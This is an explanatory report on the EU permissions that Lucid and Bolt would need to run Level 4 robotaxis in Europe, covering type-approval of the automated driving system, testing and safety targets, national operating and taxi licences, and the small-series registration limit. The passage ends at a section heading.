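# European regulatory hurdles for the Lucid–Bolt plan to run Level 4 robotaxis

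## The Lucid–Bolt plan and the permissions it needs

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver. On 17 September 2026, Lucid, a US electric car maker, and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company, announced a plan to deploy at least 25,000 robotaxis in large European cities. EU law does not forbid such a service, but no single authority can authorise it. One authority must approve the car, another must usually allow it to run without a driver, and in most places the business also needs a licence to carry paying passengers.

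### What the companies announced

Bolt runs a shared-transport business in more than 850 cities in 50 countries, according to *Lucid and Bolt target 25,000 autonomous vehicles across Europe* (Browning, 2026). It lacks a driverless car, and under the plan it would develop one with Lucid. The car would be based on Lucid's Midsize platform, the common base for a coming line of smaller cars. The companies want a version ready to take a self-driving system, which in practice means steering, brakes and power supplies that a computer can control and that have back-ups if one fails. The computers and sensors would follow Hyperion, a reference design from the US chip company Nvidia.

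Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Bolt's autonomous-driving unit will help set the requirements for the vehicle, its software, its safety and the rider's experience, and that Bolt "intends to own and operate the fleet". Bolt's role as operator matters most for the law, because whoever runs driverless cars must normally ask permission to run them. Bolt, not Lucid, would therefore handle most of the paperwork after the car's approval.

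Holloway (2026) reported in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain* that the pact carried no firm order yet. In the joint release, Lucid (2026) wrote that Bolt "aims to deploy" at least 25,000 vehicles, and the Spanish version, in Europa Press' *Lucid y Bolt se asocian para desarrollar e implementar movilidad autónoma* (2026), uses the equivalent "tiene como objetivo". Browning wrote more firmly that Bolt "has agreed to deploy" the cars, and other outlets used similar words.

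The 25,000 Lucid cars are a target. Bolt has set a date for a larger target of 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035, some of them presumably from the carmaker Stellantis, its partner in a Luxembourg pilot. If the Lucid cars are part of that total and the first enter service in 2028, Bolt would have to add a little over 3,000 of them a year for eight years. That is about twice the 1,500 cars of one approved design that a maker may register in a year under the EU's small-series scheme.

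A 2028 start may be optimistic. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*, published on the day of the announcement, that Lucid had just delayed the platform the plan depends on. As of November, the company still planned the first Midsize launch for the second half of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). By then, a larger loan from Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, Lucid's main backer, had raised its available funds to $3.75 billion, enough to keep it running into the fourth quarter of 2027 but with little slack if the launch slips. Further delays could also hold up the permissions, because an authority can only certify a finished design.

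Lucid has a separate deal with Uber and Nuro, a US developer of self-driving software. When Lucid announced the deal in July 2025, the aim was 20,000 or more cars over six years, and it has since grown to at least 35,000. Ashraf (2026), in *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe*, reported in May that the partners were also preparing for a European rollout, with timing dependent on approvals in each market.

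### What has changed since September

In September the companies had named no supplier of driving software. *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Bolt chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack on 21 October. Alpamayo is the software that drives the car. Hyperion, also from Nvidia, is a set of computers and sensors that a carmaker can pair with another company's software. Bolt and Nvidia will tune Alpamayo for European roads, and Bolt plans to put it in cars from several makers, starting with Lucid.

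The partners also said they will start in Madrid in 2027. At first, the cars will carry no riders. They will collect driving data that Bolt and Nvidia can use to develop and validate the software, and even this data collection still needs regulators' approval. Germany and France come next. Bolt has not said which Lucid model will go to Madrid, but it could well be an older one because the first Midsize car is due so late in the year.

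None of this sets a date for carrying paying passengers, and the October news did not include an order for cars. Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, looked at Bolt's programme and several others that use Hyperion and found none running as a full commercial service on public roads.

### One ride in Madrid

Most of the legal terms refer to things that happen on a single trip. Some years from now, a woman might get off a train at Atocha station in Madrid at ten on a wet evening and order a Bolt to Chamberí, a district a few kilometres north. A Lucid would pull up with nobody in the front.

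The *automated driving system*, or ADS, is the hardware and software that together drive the car. It consists of the sensors that detect a cyclist ahead, the computers, and the Alpamayo code that makes the car wait behind her. Regulators approve the whole system because the parts do not drive separately, and even good software drives badly with a badly placed camera.

*Level 4* comes from a scale of driving automation, running from 0 to 5, that the engineering body SAE International maintains. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road all the time. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over when the car signals for it. A Level 4 car does all the driving within stated conditions and needs no human to take over. The woman can fall asleep, and she need not hold a driving licence. (Level 5 would be the same thing with no conditions at all. Nobody sells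 it.)

Those stated conditions are the *operational design domain*, or ODD: the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which the ADS is designed to drive. For this car, the ODD might cover central Madrid, on streets with limits up to 50 km/h, day and night, in rain but not snow. The trip to Chamberí falls within the ODD, but a motorway trip to the airport does not, so Bolt should never offer it. If snow starts to fall halfway through a ride, the car has to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a safe stopped state, by itself. It might turn into a side street, pull over and switch on its hazard lights while Bolt sends help. With a narrow ODD, a developer has less to prove but fewer rides to sell. Much of the business case for a robotaxi service depends on how far its operator can widen the ODD, and the operator has to satisfy a regulator again each time.

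*Type-approval*, which happened long before the woman reached Atocha, is official certification, before sale, that every car built to one design meets the rules. An *approval authority*, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands, examined the design and the maker's production controls. The maker then issued each car with a certificate stating that it matches the approved design. No official inspected her particular car. Approval applies to a *vehicle type*, meaning cars that share certain defined design features. This works well for headlamps and seat belts, which stay as they left the factory, but less well for driving software, which the maker keeps changing for as long as the car is on the road.

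### Three layers of permission

Type-approval would allow the car to be registered, but it would not entitle Bolt to operate it in Madrid without a driver or to charge passengers for rides.

| Permission | Whose rules | Who decides | Likely applicant | What it adds to the ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the car and its ADS | EU | The approval authority of one member state | Lucid, with evidence from Nvidia | Bolt can register the car |
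| Operating permission | National | A national or regional transport authority | Bolt, with documents from Lucid and Nvidia | The car can drive without a driver, usually in a named area |
| Passenger-transport licence | National or local | A ministry, region or city | Bolt, or a local company that works for it | Bolt can take a fare |

The permissions come in this order because an authority deciding whether driverless cars may use its streets will first want to know that the cars are sound, and a city that licenses taxis will want to know that they may legally drive. But any one of the permissions can be refused even if the others are granted. With an approved car but no operating permission, Bolt could not run the car without a driver. With both but no licence, it could run driverless cars in Madrid and perhaps carry passengers for free, but it could not charge fares.

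Bolt would fairly clearly apply for the second and third permissions, because it wants to own and operate the fleet. It is less clear who would apply for the first. Under Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the EU's main law on approving cars, the manufacturer takes responsibility for the whole vehicle, including parts it bought from others, which suggests that Lucid would apply. But Lucid is building a car that is ready for an ADS, and another company supplies the ADS. The regulation also allows approval in stages, in which a second company completes a car that a first company built and takes responsibility for what it added. Because Bolt wants the same software in several makers' cars, a company that specialises in fitting and certifying it could conceivably take on that second stage. Lucid is still the most likely applicant, but it would be taking responsibility for the behaviour of software that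 Nvidia wrote and Bolt helped to tune.

Nvidia anticipated this and released a framework called Halos SAFE with the October news. It links simulation, bench tests of software and hardware, road tests and fleet monitoring into evidence that an assessor can trace, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, is among the partners in the assessment work. The framework should make Lucid's file easier to assemble, but it does not replace the authority's own judgement. Evidence from one maker's car also does not fully apply to another's, because the brakes and camera heights differ.

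The 2027 Madrid programme needs none of the three permissions in the table, at least at first. Gathering data with test cars and no passengers requires a test authorisation, which European countries generally grant under separate, lighter rules. Jevgeni Kabanov, who heads Bolt's autonomous driving, praised the Madrid region for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility". The region's support helps, but a test authorisation gives little indication of when permission to sell rides will come. Great Britain, which is outside the EU, has its own versions of all three permissions.

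### Why the EU does not issue one permit

EU member states have long shared technical rules for cars, so a maker that wins approval in one country can sell in all of them. In 2022 the Commission extended this system to driverless cars with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets out what an automated driving system (ADS) must be able to do. The regulation's preamble leaves member states the right to regulate how these vehicles circulate and how they serve local transport, so each country still decides how approved vehicles may be used.

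That split reflects how traffic law developed. Speed limits, fines, police powers and drivers' duties are mostly national matters, and a driverless car complicates nearly all of them. Type approval doesn't settle whom the police fine when the car runs a red light, who must stay at the scene after a collision, or who talks to the ambulance crew, so national parliaments have to legislate on these questions.

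The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic limits what national parliaments can permit in the many European countries that have joined it. Under Article 8, "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver," by which its drafters meant a person. A 2016 amendment allowed systems that a driver could override or switch off, but that does not cover a car with nobody in the front. Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022, treats the driver requirement as satisfied while the car is using an ADS, provided that the ADS complies with the applicable domestic and international technical rules and with domestic legislation on operation. This applies only within the country whose domestic rules those are. Article 34 bis therefore removes an obstacle but does not grant permission. Where a country has no law on driverless operation, there is no domestic legislation for the ADS to comply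 with, and Bolt cannot rely on the treaty instead. Spain signed the convention in 1968 but left it unratified for decades, relying on the 1949 Geneva Convention, which also requires a driver and has no equivalent of Article 34 bis.

The rules for carrying passengers for money are even more local. The EU's treaties give it a share of the power over transport, but it has never adopted common rules for taxis and private-hire cars in cities. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled on a case that a Barcelona taxi association had brought against Uber. Uber argued that it merely ran an app and so enjoyed the EU's freedom to offer digital services across borders. The court held that Uber's service, which connected passengers with non-professional drivers, was a service in the field of transport, and that member states could therefore regulate it themselves. Bolt would have an even weaker argument with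 a robotaxi fleet, since it would own the cars and sell the rides itself. Even a Lucid that the KBA had approved for the whole EU would still need whatever licences Madrid and Munich each require.

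## Getting the car and its driving system approved in the EU

Approval of the car is the only permission that EU law governs entirely, and Lucid needs it before Bolt's own applications can get far. In the EU, an authority has to certify a design before the maker can sell any cars, whereas US carmakers certify their own cars and the regulator steps in later if something is wrong. Apostolos Tzitzikostas, the EU's transport commissioner, pointed to that difference in January 2026, after Barbara Bonte, a member of the European Parliament, asked why Europe was lagging behind on self-driving cars. He added in their written exchange, *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union* (2025), that an authority could already approve a driverless car under the existing rules.

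### The laws and the order of steps

Three EU laws govern an application for approval. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets the procedure for approving a whole car, including who applies, who decides and what certificate the maker gets. Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, on general safety, lists the safety equipment a new car needs. Automated cars also need further systems, such as one that replaces the driver's control and one that gives the car information about its surroundings. According to the preamble of Regulation 2019/2144, as reproduced in the legal database Lexaris, the procedure and penalties of Regulation 2018/858 apply to it in full.

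The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), or the ADS regulation, sets out the technical detail on driverless cars. Member states backed it in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles (TCMV) on 5 July 2022, and it took effect that September, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*. The Commission amended it in March 2026, mainly to deal with cars that park themselves.

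Lucid would start by choosing an approval authority. As a company from outside the EU, it must appoint a representative inside the EU to deal with that authority, according to *Motor Vehicles*, a guide by the consultancy Obelis. It can then collect approvals for the car's systems one by one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (2022) lists more than 85 items, from seat-belt anchorages to protection against cyberattacks, although some apply only to lorries, buses or trailers. The ADS gets its own certificate, which is added to the other approvals. Once Lucid has all the required approvals, the authority certifies the whole car. A *technical service*, which is a laboratory or inspection body designated by the authority, does much of the hands-on testing.

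### Which driverless cars the rules cover

Under the European Commission's regulation, an authority can approve an automated driving system (ADS) for only three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, driving a predefined route with a fixed start and end ("hub-to-hub"), and valet parking, in which the car parks itself and comes back when its owner calls it.

A robotaxi fits the predefined-area use, because riders choose where in the area to get in and out. A shuttle that ran only between Atocha and the airport would count as hub-to-hub. A private car that could drive its owner anywhere in Europe would fit none of the three uses. Member states don't have to draw the areas, so in practice the applicant draws one when it describes the ODD.

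The ADS certificate has an annex that lists the member states and specific areas where the manufacturer has declared that the system follows local traffic rules. This weakens the usual advantage of EU approval, which is that a maker obtains it once and sells everywhere. If Lucid wins approval for Madrid and Bolt then wants to open in Munich, the authority would have to amend the approval and might ask for more tests, according to guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025). A plan for 25,000 cars in large European cities therefore implies many amendments, even if each is much smaller than the first application.

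Under the same guidance, the applicant needs evidence on traffic rules for every country in the ODD, but the authority does not have to test the car in each of them. This helps Lucid, because a Dutch authority could assess evidence that the company had gathered in Spain. Once the authority has approved the ADS for Madrid, the city should not need to repeat the driving tests, though it may still ask Bolt to show that the transport service as a whole is safe.

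### With or without a steering wheel

Lucid also has to decide whether the robotaxi keeps its driver controls. A *dual-mode vehicle* has a driver's seat, and either a person or the ADS can drive it. It may switch between the two only when stationary, so the ADS can't hand a moving car to someone who isn't ready to drive.

In a car without a full manual mode, staff may still take over for maintenance or after the car has stopped itself, but only at up to 6 km/h. They can do this on foot with a remote control if they stay within 10 metres and keep the car in sight. That is fast enough to move the car out of a junction, but getting it back to a depot outside the ODD would require a tow truck.

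The choice also affects the rules on steering and brakes. The ordinary rules, UN Regulations No 79 and No 13-H, were written for a driver who uses a steering wheel and brake pedal. The UN body that writes vehicle rules has now added requirements for dual-mode cars, which have both, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the March amendment, requires dual-mode cars with self-parking to meet the updated versions. A car with no wheel or pedals cannot meet rules that presuppose them, so its maker has to rely on the exemptions in the small-series scheme. That scheme's limit of 1,500 registrations a year still applies to robotaxis of either kind.

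Dual mode seems more likely. Lucid is developing the Midsize for private buyers, who will want a steering wheel, and Bolt needs people to be able to drive the test cars in Madrid. Removing the controls later would make room for a passenger but would require going back to the approval authority.

### What goes into the application

An application for ADS approval consists mostly of documents. Lucid would submit an information document that describes the system, a longer package that explains how it works and why it is safe, and an operating manual for Bolt, the riders and public authorities. Lucid could keep its most confidential analysis on its own premises, but the approval authority's assessors must be able to read it there. The table below lists the main subjects.

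| Subject | What the applicant has to show | How the authority can check |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Where, when and in what weather the ADS works, and that it notices when it is about to leave those conditions | Taking the car to the limits of the ODD, real or staged |
| Normal driving | The ADS follows local traffic rules, obeys police officers and does not hold up traffic | Road tests at junctions, roundabouts, crossings and roadworks |
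| Critical situations | The ADS avoids collisions that one could reasonably foresee | Track tests with dummy cars, motorcycles, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Faults | The ADS detects its own failures and reaches a minimal risk condition if it cannot continue | Creating faults on purpose |
| Remote intervention | Staff can see into and around the car, talk to riders and open powered doors | Cutting the connection or leaving the operator's chair empty |
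| Data recording | The car stores collisions, emergency manoeuvres, failures and requests for remote help, with time, place and software version | Reading out the data after the tests |

The *safety concept*, which ties these together, describes the measures that keep the car safe both when something breaks and when everything works but the situation is difficult, such as low sun shining into a camera. For each serious hazard, the applicant explains what the ADS will do and what back-up it has. Lucid would have to analyse both what could cause a given accident and what accident a given fault could cause.

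When the car heads for a minimal risk condition, it should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 50 km/h takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. The car should stop in the safest possible place, and it may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. Riders must have a way to ask the car to stop. If a crash is unavoidable and the ADS can only choose whom to endanger, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put riders' lives ahead of the lives of people outside.

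The rules also limit what Bolt's remote staff may do. A *remote intervention operator* can confirm a manoeuvre that a stationary car has proposed, change the route or tell the car to stop. After an emergency stop, the operator can ask the ADS to move to a better spot at up to 6 km/h. The operator may never drive the car, so a company that planned to have staff steer stuck robotaxis remotely would need a different legal basis.

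### The audit of the company

Before it can approve the ADS, the authority also has to audit the applicant's *safety management system*, which consists of the processes the company uses to develop the ADS, track and fix failures, and monitor the cars in service. For example, the auditors look at whether the safety and cybersecurity departments communicate with each other and whether independent reviewers check the processes regularly.

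If the company passes the audit, the authority issues a certificate that lasts for up to three years. It can withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the company does not fix immediately. If the certificate is withdrawn or expires, the manufacturer can lose approval of the ADS as well. For Lucid, this means that a system that drives well could still lose its approval because the company behind it had not maintained its processes.

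### What happens in the tests

The ADS regulation sets a minimum programme of tests, and the authority drops any that fall outside the ODD. The lane-keeping test lasts at least five minutes, with one vehicle swerving ahead and another driving close alongside. In other tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses at 5 km/h, or a cyclist dummy rides straight on as the car turns right across its path. Testers also place harmless objects on the road, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, to check that the car does not brake violently for them. The tests must also confirm that the car does not keep blocking the lane, so a car that stops safely but too often could fail.

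The regulation is less clear about how many of these tests the authority must attend. Read plainly, it requires the authority to conduct or witness the whole minimum programme. Ciuffo and colleagues interpret it more loosely in their 2025 guidance. In their view, the manufacturer carries out most of the tests and the authority picks which ones to run or watch, so the authority must do some physical testing but decides how much. Their guidance is voluntary, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict, so a cautious authority could insist on more. Lucid would do well to settle this with its chosen authority early, because track time and road permits take months to arrange.

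### A worked example: the van that cuts in

Annex III of the European Commission's regulation puts numbers on several emergencies. Suppose the Lucid is driving away from Atocha at 50 km/h when a van doing 20 km/h moves into its lane. The Lucid is closing in on the van at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second. The *time to collision* is the gap between them divided by that closing speed. The ADS must avoid a crash if the time to collision, when the van is just over 30 cm into the lane, is above

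v / (2β) + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed and β is how hard the car can brake, which the regulation sets at 6 m/s². The ADS has ρ = 0.1 seconds to start braking, and the brakes need τ = 0.3 seconds to reach full force.

A car braking at a rate of β needs v²/(2β) metres to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing that distance by v gives the first term, which is a time. The other two terms account for the distance the car closes before its brakes reach full force. The formula halves τ because the brakes are partly working while their force builds up.

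For the van, the sum is 8.33/12 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 0.94 seconds. At 8.33 metres per second, that is a gap of 7.9 metres. If the van leaves 9 metres and the Lucid hits it, the Lucid has failed. If the van leaves only 5 metres, the regulation allows for the possibility that the car cannot avoid a crash. The rule applies only if the van was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

| Closing speed | Gap from which the car must avoid a crash, riders belted | Same, riders standing or unbelted |
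|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 4.0 m | 7.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 7.9 m | 15.8 m |
| 40 km/h | 13.1 m | 27.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 19.5 m | 42.4 m |

The right-hand column is more lenient because it is based on braking at only 2.4 m/s² when a vehicle cuts in. This suits a shuttle bus, where harder braking could make passengers fall over. A Lucid whose riders wear seat belts has to meet the stricter figures in any weather. If it cannot brake at 6 m/s² on ice, it needs another way to avoid the van, or its ODD has to exclude ice.

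The regulation requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a clearly visible pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the car only has to cut its speed by 20 km/h before impact, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit the pedestrian at 30 km/h and still comply. A good ADS would already have slowed down beside the van. The regulation does require the car to anticipate people it cannot yet see, but it sets no numerical standard for this.

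### How safe is safe enough

Besides passing a list of tests, the applicant must show that the ADS brings no "unreasonable risk". The regulation defines this to mean that the car exposes its occupants and other road users to no more risk than a manually driven vehicle would in comparable services and situations. The car must meet this standard both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. An ADS that was much safer than human drivers on average but worse at spotting cyclists in the dark would not qualify.

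A footnote in Annex II offers a figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. If Bolt ran 25,000 cars for 12 hours a day, they would operate for 109.5 million hours a year. At the footnote's rate, they would be involved in about 11 deaths a year, including those of pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Joint Research Centre's first guidance on the ADS regulation, stresses that the footnote's figure is only an example and that the manufacturer may choose another measure if it can justify it. Those 11 deaths are therefore not an allowance. The figure averages buses, coaches, lorries and cars across the EU, but a robotaxi is better compared with a taxi in the same kind of area. Counting by the hour also hides differences in speed. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour amounts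 to 5 deaths per billion kilometres at a city average of 20 km/h, but 1.25 at a motorway average of 80 km/h.

A stricter target may also be justified. Accident statistics include drunk and reckless drivers, but under the regulation manufacturers are to consider how well careful, competent drivers do. The guidance suggests a more ambitious threshold to account for this, and notes that the public may be less forgiving of crashes by driverless cars. With a target ten times stricter, 25,000 cars would correspond to about one death a year.

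### Why driving alone cannot prove it

Lucid and Bolt could not realistically demonstrate either rate by driving test cars and counting deaths. If deaths occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, they would need to drive without a death for long enough that a car with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That gives T = −ln(0.05)/10⁻⁷, or about 30 million hours.

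A test fleet of 200 cars driving 12 hours a day logs 876,000 hours a year, so it would need 34 years to reach 30 million hours. A single death would raise that to about 54 years. The software would also change many times during testing, and each major change would cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count. The full fleet of 25,000 cars could log the 30 million hours in 100 days, but Bolt cannot have that fleet until the approval is granted.

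A car that only just meets the target would also fail the test 19 times out of 20. To have a 50% chance of passing, it would have to be more than four times as safe as the target requires.

An applicant therefore has to build most of its case from scenarios. In the 2024 guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues describe three approaches that applicants may combine. In one, the developer simulates many normal and critical situations, varies the speeds, distances and sensor errors, and weights each result by how often that situation occurs on real roads. Another replays recordings of whole real trips with the latest software to estimate how often the car would have crashed and how badly.

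The remaining approach uses real driving but breaks the risk into parts. Suppose a camera misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, a radar does the same, and the car hits the pedestrian only if both miss. If the misses are independent, both sensors will miss once in 100 million encounters. Proving that directly would take about 300 million encounters without a double miss. Testing each sensor separately takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss by that sensor, which a test fleet can manage.

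The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Heavy rain at night can blind a camera and also degrade a radar, so the two fail together far more often than the multiplication predicts. The simulation methods have a similar problem, because their results are only as good as the list of scenarios and the model of the sensors. A developer can simulate a child running after a ball ten million times and learn nothing about a situation that nobody thought to include. Ciuffo and colleagues concede much of this, warning that simulated results are valid only if the scenarios are accurate and sufficiently complete, that data on the most severe crashes are scarce, and that simply adding up the remaining risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

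The ADS regulation offers some protection against this. The manufacturer has to compare its simulator with physical tests, state how uncertain the results are and leave a safety margin that reflects that uncertainty. In their 2025 guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues add that the authority should approve the simulation tools before the manufacturer uses them for the approval tests. Simulation may never replace the physical tests in the minimum programme. These precautions are sensible, but they guard better against a bad simulator than against a missing scenario. The applicant also chooses the safety target, the comparison and most of the scenarios, and the authority reviews the result largely through spot checks. Much will depend on the skill of the authority's assessors, few of whom have assessed many driverless cars.

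### Who answers for the system

The manufacturer, most likely Lucid, must sign the statement that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, the manufacturer is responsible even for stages of design and construction in which it took no part.

Nvidia cannot get Alpamayo approved once for every car. The certificate covers a vehicle type with regard to its ADS, which means cars that do not differ in any feature that significantly affects how the system performs. A Lucid and a Volvo running the same code would be different types, so each manufacturer, including Lucid, would need its own certificate, though Nvidia could reuse much of its evidence.

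Lucid must therefore have a good deal of control over its partners. The original rules required the manufacturer to make arrangements with its suppliers so that their safety management met the main standards too. The European Commission's 2026 amendment widened this to any organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS. That clearly includes Nvidia. It also includes Bolt, which is helping to tune the software and will run the cars. If Bolt's control room staff ignored a pattern of failures, the authority could treat that as a gap in Lucid's safety management as well.

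The contracts will need to cover access to evidence. Under the 2024 guidance from Ciuffo and colleagues, a general description with the maker and model is enough for hardware that a third party developed, provided that the authority can see the specifications on request. That may suit a radar but hardly the software that makes every driving decision, so Nvidia will have to open far more of its work to the assessors, if not necessarily to Lucid. If the case relies on results from Nvidia's simulator, Lucid must also explain why it trusts them. Lucid can try to recover money from Nvidia if the software is faulty, but it cannot use a contract to transfer to Nvidia the duties it owes the authority.

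If a specialist company fitted the ADS as a second stage of the approval, that company would need the audit, the evidence and the access to Nvidia, while Lucid would be responsible for the base car. This would also add a fourth company to the arrangement.

### What Lucid could file today

Nobody could have completed the application in September. The information document asks for the control units, the sensors and their positions, and the software's structure, version and validation results. Most of those entries would have been blank because there was no software supplier. Bolt chose Alpamayo in October, so an applicant could now name the software, but the validation results do not exist yet because Bolt and Nvidia still have to adapt the software to European roads.

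The car is also unfinished. The file must include each sensor's mounting angle and how far it may deviate, and the authority has to reassess changes to the sensors or their position. If Bolt gathers its first Madrid data with an older Lucid model, it will learn a lot about the city's streets, but Lucid will have to show how far the results apply to a Midsize with a different roofline and brakes.

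Lucid has some experience with European approval, which it needed to register the Air saloons it already sells in Germany, the Netherlands and other European countries. But that approval covers a car that a person drives. It does not extend to an ADS or to the Midsize, which is a new vehicle type. Lucid can mostly reuse the know-how it gained from dealing with a European authority and having to show that its production matches an approved design.

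Lucid could begin the safety management audit first, since it concerns the company's processes and does not require a finished car. But a certificate obtained in mid-2027 would expire by mid-2030, and if the Midsize is delayed again, Lucid might have to renew it before Bolt has carried many passengers.

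## The limit of 1,500 cars a year, and the ways past it

A successful application would still not let Bolt buy 25,000 cars. Since 2022 the EU has approved robotaxis under its *small series* scheme, which sets lighter requirements for vehicles that sell in low numbers. The scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type in the EU per year. In 2026 the Commission removed this limit for cars that park themselves, and it has said it will do the same for robotaxis. Lucid could try other routes in the meantime, though none looks quicker.

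### What the limit counts

The limit applies to the number of new cars each year, not to the total size of a fleet. Under the EU's vehicle approval regulation, a car counts toward the limit when a company puts it on the market, registers it or brings it into service. A Lucid that Bolt registers in 2028 therefore does not count toward the 2029 limit, but Bolt cannot carry unused quota into the next year.

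The limit covers the whole EU. If Bolt put 900 cars of one type in Madrid, it would have 600 left that year for the rest of the EU. Cars in Great Britain do not count. The limit applies to each vehicle type, not each operator, so if Uber wanted the same Midsize robotaxi for its European service, it would compete with Bolt for the same 1,500 cars a year.

Lucid's ordinary sales need not prevent it from using the small-series scheme for robotaxis. For cars with human drivers, the most lenient version of the scheme is open only to makers that register no more than 1,500 vehicles a year in total, and it excludes designs derived from a mass-produced car. When the European Commission opened the scheme to driverless cars in 2022, it gave them a separate table of requirements without those two conditions. A robotaxi can therefore share its platform with a car that Lucid sells in large numbers.

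### What makes two cars different types

Passenger cars belong to one type if they have the same manufacturer's name and the same design of the essential parts of the body. Within a type, the law distinguishes *variants*, which differ in features such as the number of driven axles, and *versions*, which differ in smaller features such as motor power or the number of seats. The quota applies to the whole type, so a manufacturer cannot raise it by adding variants or versions.

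| Change to the robotaxi | Legal result | Another 1,500 cars a year? |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger motor, or one seat fewer | New version | No |
| All-wheel drive instead of two-wheel drive | New variant | No |
| A different body on the same floor and front structure | New type, unless Lucid asks to treat both as one | Yes, if separate |
| A completely different body | New type | Yes |
| A car from another maker | New type | Yes |

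So Lucid could legitimately increase its quota by building robotaxis with two or three different bodies on the Midsize platform. Each would need its own approval and ADS certificate. Bolt could more easily buy cars from other makers as well. That would help it reach 100,000 autonomous vehicles but would help little with the 25,000 Lucids.

The definition of a type covers vehicles that share "at least" the listed features, which seems to let a maker define a type more narrowly. Lucid would need to do this to separate its robotaxis from the private Midsize, whose sales could otherwise use up the quota in weeks. Lucid might also want to split identical robotaxis into two types, but an authority would have good reason to refuse, because that would make the limit ineffective.

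The manufacturer's name may offer another loophole. If a specialist company completes a car that Lucid began, the specialist holds the approval for the finished car. On a literal reading of the rules, two specialists fitting the same software to the same Lucid model would produce two types. Relying on this would be risky, because any authority could treat it as evasion.

### How far 1,500 a year goes

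With *k* types and a full quota every year, Bolt could register 1,500 × *k* × *t* cars in *t* years. With one type, reaching the target of 25,000 cars would take 16.7 years, so if Bolt started in 2028, it would register the last of them in 2044. In the eight years from 2028 to 2035, it could register 12,000 cars with one type, less than half the target, and 24,000 with two. Bolt would therefore need three types to reach 25,000 by the end of 2035.

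Those sums leave out wear. Robotaxis run long hours, and Bolt will have to replace them. If a car lasts *L* years, the fleet can never exceed 1,500 × *k* × *L*. The last column of the table assumes that cars last five years.

| Types | Cars registered from 2028 to 2035 | Years needed to register 25,000 | Largest fleet if cars last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 17 | 7,500 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 9 | 15,000 |
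| 3 | 36,000 | 6 | 22,500 |
| 4 | 48,000 | 5 | 30,000 |

So three types are enough to register 25,000 cars by 2035, but they can keep 25,000 on the road only if each car lasts at least five and a half years. The announced plan to deploy "at least" 25,000 could mean either total registrations or cars on the road at the same time.

A slow start would also reduce the total number of cars Bolt could register. Suppose it registers 200 cars in 2028 and 800 in 2029, then fills the quota in each of the next six years. It would have registered 19,000 cars by the end of 2035 with two vehicle types, or 28,000 with three. The first two years are unlikely to go faster than that, so the limit would start to constrain Bolt only around 2030.

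### How self-parking cars got past the limit

The European Commission needed two legal acts to free automated valet parking from the limit. The first, its amendment of 3 March 2026, sets the technical requirements. A self-parking car may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in its path. In tests, the car must stop every time for the smallest person it can detect, whether that person is behind a curve, at the top or bottom of a ramp, or in the middle of a parking space.

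After this act, carmakers still had to wait for another one to remove the limit, although Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), an article on a European website about automated mobility, credited the first act with removing it. Regulation 2018/858 has a table of the rules that a vehicle must meet for approval in *unlimited series*, the normal scheme for mass-produced cars, and the table did not include valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added it as item E11. The Commission adopted the regulation on 23 March, but it appeared in the EU's Official Journal only on 2 June and took effect on 22 June.

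The Commission could not simply combine the two acts, because it makes them under different powers. It writes technical rules for driverless cars through implementing acts, on which member states vote in the TCMV. It changes the table through delegated acts, to which the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers can object within a set period. Sixteen weeks passed between the adoption of the first act and the day the second took effect.

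### When robotaxis could follow

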